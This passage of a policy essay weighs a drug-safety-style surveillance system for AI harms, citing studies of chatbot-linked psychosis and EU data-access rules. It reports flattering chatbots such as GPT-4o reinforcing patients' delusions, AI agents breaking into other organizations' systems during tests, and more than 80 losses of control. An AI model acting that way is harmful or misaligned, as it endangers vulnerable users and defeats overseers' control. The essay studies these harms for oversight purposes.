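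There is reason to doubt an effect that large, because households one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The method divides by roughly this difference, so any other effect of 2021 habits on later leisure would be magnified about forty times. The design is still more informative than a developer's usage total, because it has a comparison group and a record of what people did elsewhere.

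The panel is limited for studying harm because it has no medical records, does not yet cover phones, and is too small for rare events. If ChatGPT caused a psychotic episode in one household in 100,000, the panel would contain about two such households even if every household in the panel used it.

### Insurers and hospitals

Health insurers record hospital stays for psychosis and self-harm, but they have no record of chatbot use because nobody bills them for it. Looking for a rise in total admissions would be a weak test of whether chatbots cause harm. If one young adult in ten used chatbots heavily, and this doubled their risk of psychosis, psychosis admissions in the whole age group would rise by only 10%, and many other things could cause a rise of that size.

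Insurers that cover businesses against losses involving AI will presumably learn about some harms from claims. They would see only losses that a policy covers, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used their files.

Doctors sometimes record that a patient uses a chatbot, and researchers have begun searching for these notes. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study of health records from nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark. The researchers, who did not need patients' consent, searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found these terms in the records of 126 patients. For 38 patients, the notes were compatible with the chatbot having made their illness worse, most often by reinforcing a delusion. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

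Only about one patient in 430 had a chatbot mentioned in their notes, whereas surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* found that roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. Those surveys covered the general public or people who already used AI, and there are few such estimates for patients, but the notes clearly miss most of the use. The Danish team attributed part of the rise in mentions over time to staff becoming more aware of chatbots, much as publicity increases the number of adverse event reports about drugs.

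At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a Sentinel partner, researchers searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes 73 patients. The researchers judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", mostly cases in which the AI had reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with one, so a simple keyword search would have wrongly counted them as users.

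Most of the 28 cases of AI psychosis came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, an unusually flattering model, in May 2024. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular, because more than half of the study period also came after that date, and chatbot use and doctors' awareness of chatbots were both growing. The researchers could not calculate a rate for each model because they did not know how many of the hospital's patients used it.

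One fairly easy improvement would be for doctors to ask patients about their AI use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, recommends that they consider asking which models a patient uses, for what purpose and how often. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This would link each patient's AI use to their outcome. If patients supply their own logs, the researchers won't need a developer's permission, though patients who agree may differ from those who refuse.

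Researchers may not be able to buy the logs. US lawmakers want to ban the sale of health data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). Depending on its wording, a ban could also affect researchers who pay a company for access.

Databases of news stories cannot substitute for these records. The OECD's AI incident monitor counts the Danish study's 38 possible cases as a single incident. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), also says that chatbot use directly led to worse illness, which the Danish researchers were careful not to claim.

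### Cybersecurity authorities

Organizations keep records of break-ins, and some must report them to a government authority. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers makers of software and connected devices, began requiring reports of serious incidents on September 11, 2026. These records are independent of AI developers, but they describe what the attacker did and rarely identify who or what it was. Hugging Face knew within days that it was under attack, but not that the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI.

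An investigator could sometimes trace an attack through the companies that host the attacker's software. The victim's logs show the internet addresses the attack came from, and a cloud company's billing records may show who was renting the machines at those addresses. Matching these records would be roughly like linking a hospital stay to a prescription, except that a capable attacker would try to hide the trail, which patients have no reason to do.

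No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used an authority's reports to measure attacks by AI systems. The authorities have good reason to keep the details private, since an account of how an attack worked can help other attackers.

### A legal right to the developer's own data

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which subjects it to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act from January 2027. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that researchers approved by regulators will be able to request OpenAI's data to study "systemic risks", including effects on mental well-being. Other researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

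The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Companies that break the act can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover, a much heavier penalty than the FDA's fines for neglecting an ordered study.

This would let outsiders choose the question and do the analysis, as the FDA does with Sentinel. But OpenAI would still have recorded the data, and it could resist some requests by citing confidentiality or trade secrets, which the rules protect (Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Join the DSA Big Leagues*, 2026). It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, because the Commission based it on the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function may count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess.

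The American system has no equivalent. The DSA also does not set up a program with its own staff and budget to investigate one question after another, so what researchers learn will depend on who applies and who pays them.

### The case for a Sentinel for AI

Supporters first argue that chatbots have so many users that even a rare harm can affect many people. If a chatbot with 400 million users causes a psychotic episode in one user in 100,000 each year, it harms 4,000 people a year. By the rule of three, a developer would have to follow about 300,000 test users for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and would then have to distinguish that case from the psychosis that occurs anyway. A large enough set of linked records could reveal such a harm, which testing before release cannot find.

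Gailmard and colleagues argue for adverse event reports because testing has limits, and the same reasoning supports a system that does not wait for reports. Stein and colleagues want governments to connect data on use with data on harm, and they cite drug monitoring as a partial success. They think governments are best placed to lead this work because civil society groups lack access and companies have little incentive to share.

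AI use should also be easier to measure than drug use. An insurer knows that a patient collected the pills but not whether she took them, while a chatbot's logs can show every exchange and when it happened. Frequent model updates could also help, because when a developer replaces one model with another overnight, millions of people switch at the same time for reasons unrelated to their health. Researchers could compare the same users before and after the switch, as Sentinel does with its self-controlled designs.

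Supporters don't think the current lack of linked data settles the matter. The FDA had no common data format and no agreements with insurers when Congress ordered it to build Sentinel, and the full system took more than eight years to launch. Sentinel's running costs are small compared with what governments would lose by acting on a false alarm or missing a real harm.

### The case against

Doubters reply that the AI risks governments worry about most do not involve ordinary customers. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. A model that only its developer uses has no outside host, paying customers or comparison group. All the records that a system like Sentinel would search are on the developer's own computers.

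Surveillance also detects harm only after it has happened. This is tolerable for drugs because they injure patients one at a time, and what is learned from the first hundred cases can protect the next million people. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon might cause all its harm at once. A dangerous capability that nobody has yet released or misused leaves no trace in anyone's records.

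AI models also change so quickly that a government might establish that one was harmful only after its developer had replaced it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that capable new open models could win a significant share of use within weeks, and that two DeepSeek models made up more than half of open-model use on OpenRouter in late 2024 but had lost their dominance by the middle of 2025. Sentinel's study of infections in patients taking ustekinumab took seven or eight years, but the drug stayed the same during that time. The Vanderbilt researchers were still collecting records on GPT-4o's users almost two years after its release.

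Rare disasters leave too few events to analyze. If five years pass without an AI catastrophe as California's law defines it, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 5 per year, or more than one every two years, because the arithmetic behind the rule of three works for years as well as patients. A larger database would not help, because there is only one world to observe.

The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, thinks FDA-style methods fit finished applications best, because a regulator can check whether a product does its particular job safely. Nobody can list in advance all the possible harms of the general models underneath those applications. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to the whole system, may be a better guide. Sentinel's TreeScan can search for harms that nobody has specified, but only among events that already have a code.

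### Which questions outside records can answer

| Question | Who outside the developer has records | Could a Sentinel for AI answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does heavy chatbot use worsen delusions? | Hospitals, and patients with their own logs | Probably, if researchers can link them |
| Does a hiring tool reject one group of applicants more often? | Employers | Yes, if they must take part |
| Does medical software miss more tumors after an update? | Hospitals | Yes, if they record the version |
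| How often do criminals use a particular model to break into companies? | Victims and cloud hosts | Partly |
| How often do agents escape during tests? | Occasionally a victim | No |
| Could an unreleased model help make a weapon? | Nobody | No |

Supporters have the better argument on harms to individuals from widely used products. The main obstacle in the first three rows is organizational, and Sentinel overcame a similar one with insurers. Confounding would still be a problem, because people who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot for company. As with montelukast, outside records would be more reliable for hospital admissions than for distress that never reaches a doctor.

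Even when developers update AI models quickly, a finding about one model may still apply to its successors if the developer trained them to flatter users in the same way, just as the FDA sometimes changes the labels of a whole class of drugs. But if a harm takes years to develop, researchers may never be able to tell which version caused it.

Doubters are right about laboratory incidents and untested capabilities, and more data from hospitals or hosts would not change that. Near misses are a partial exception to their point about rare disasters. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control during testing, which is enough to analyze, and a rising rate could be a warning. But outsiders have no independent record to compare with OpenAI's count.
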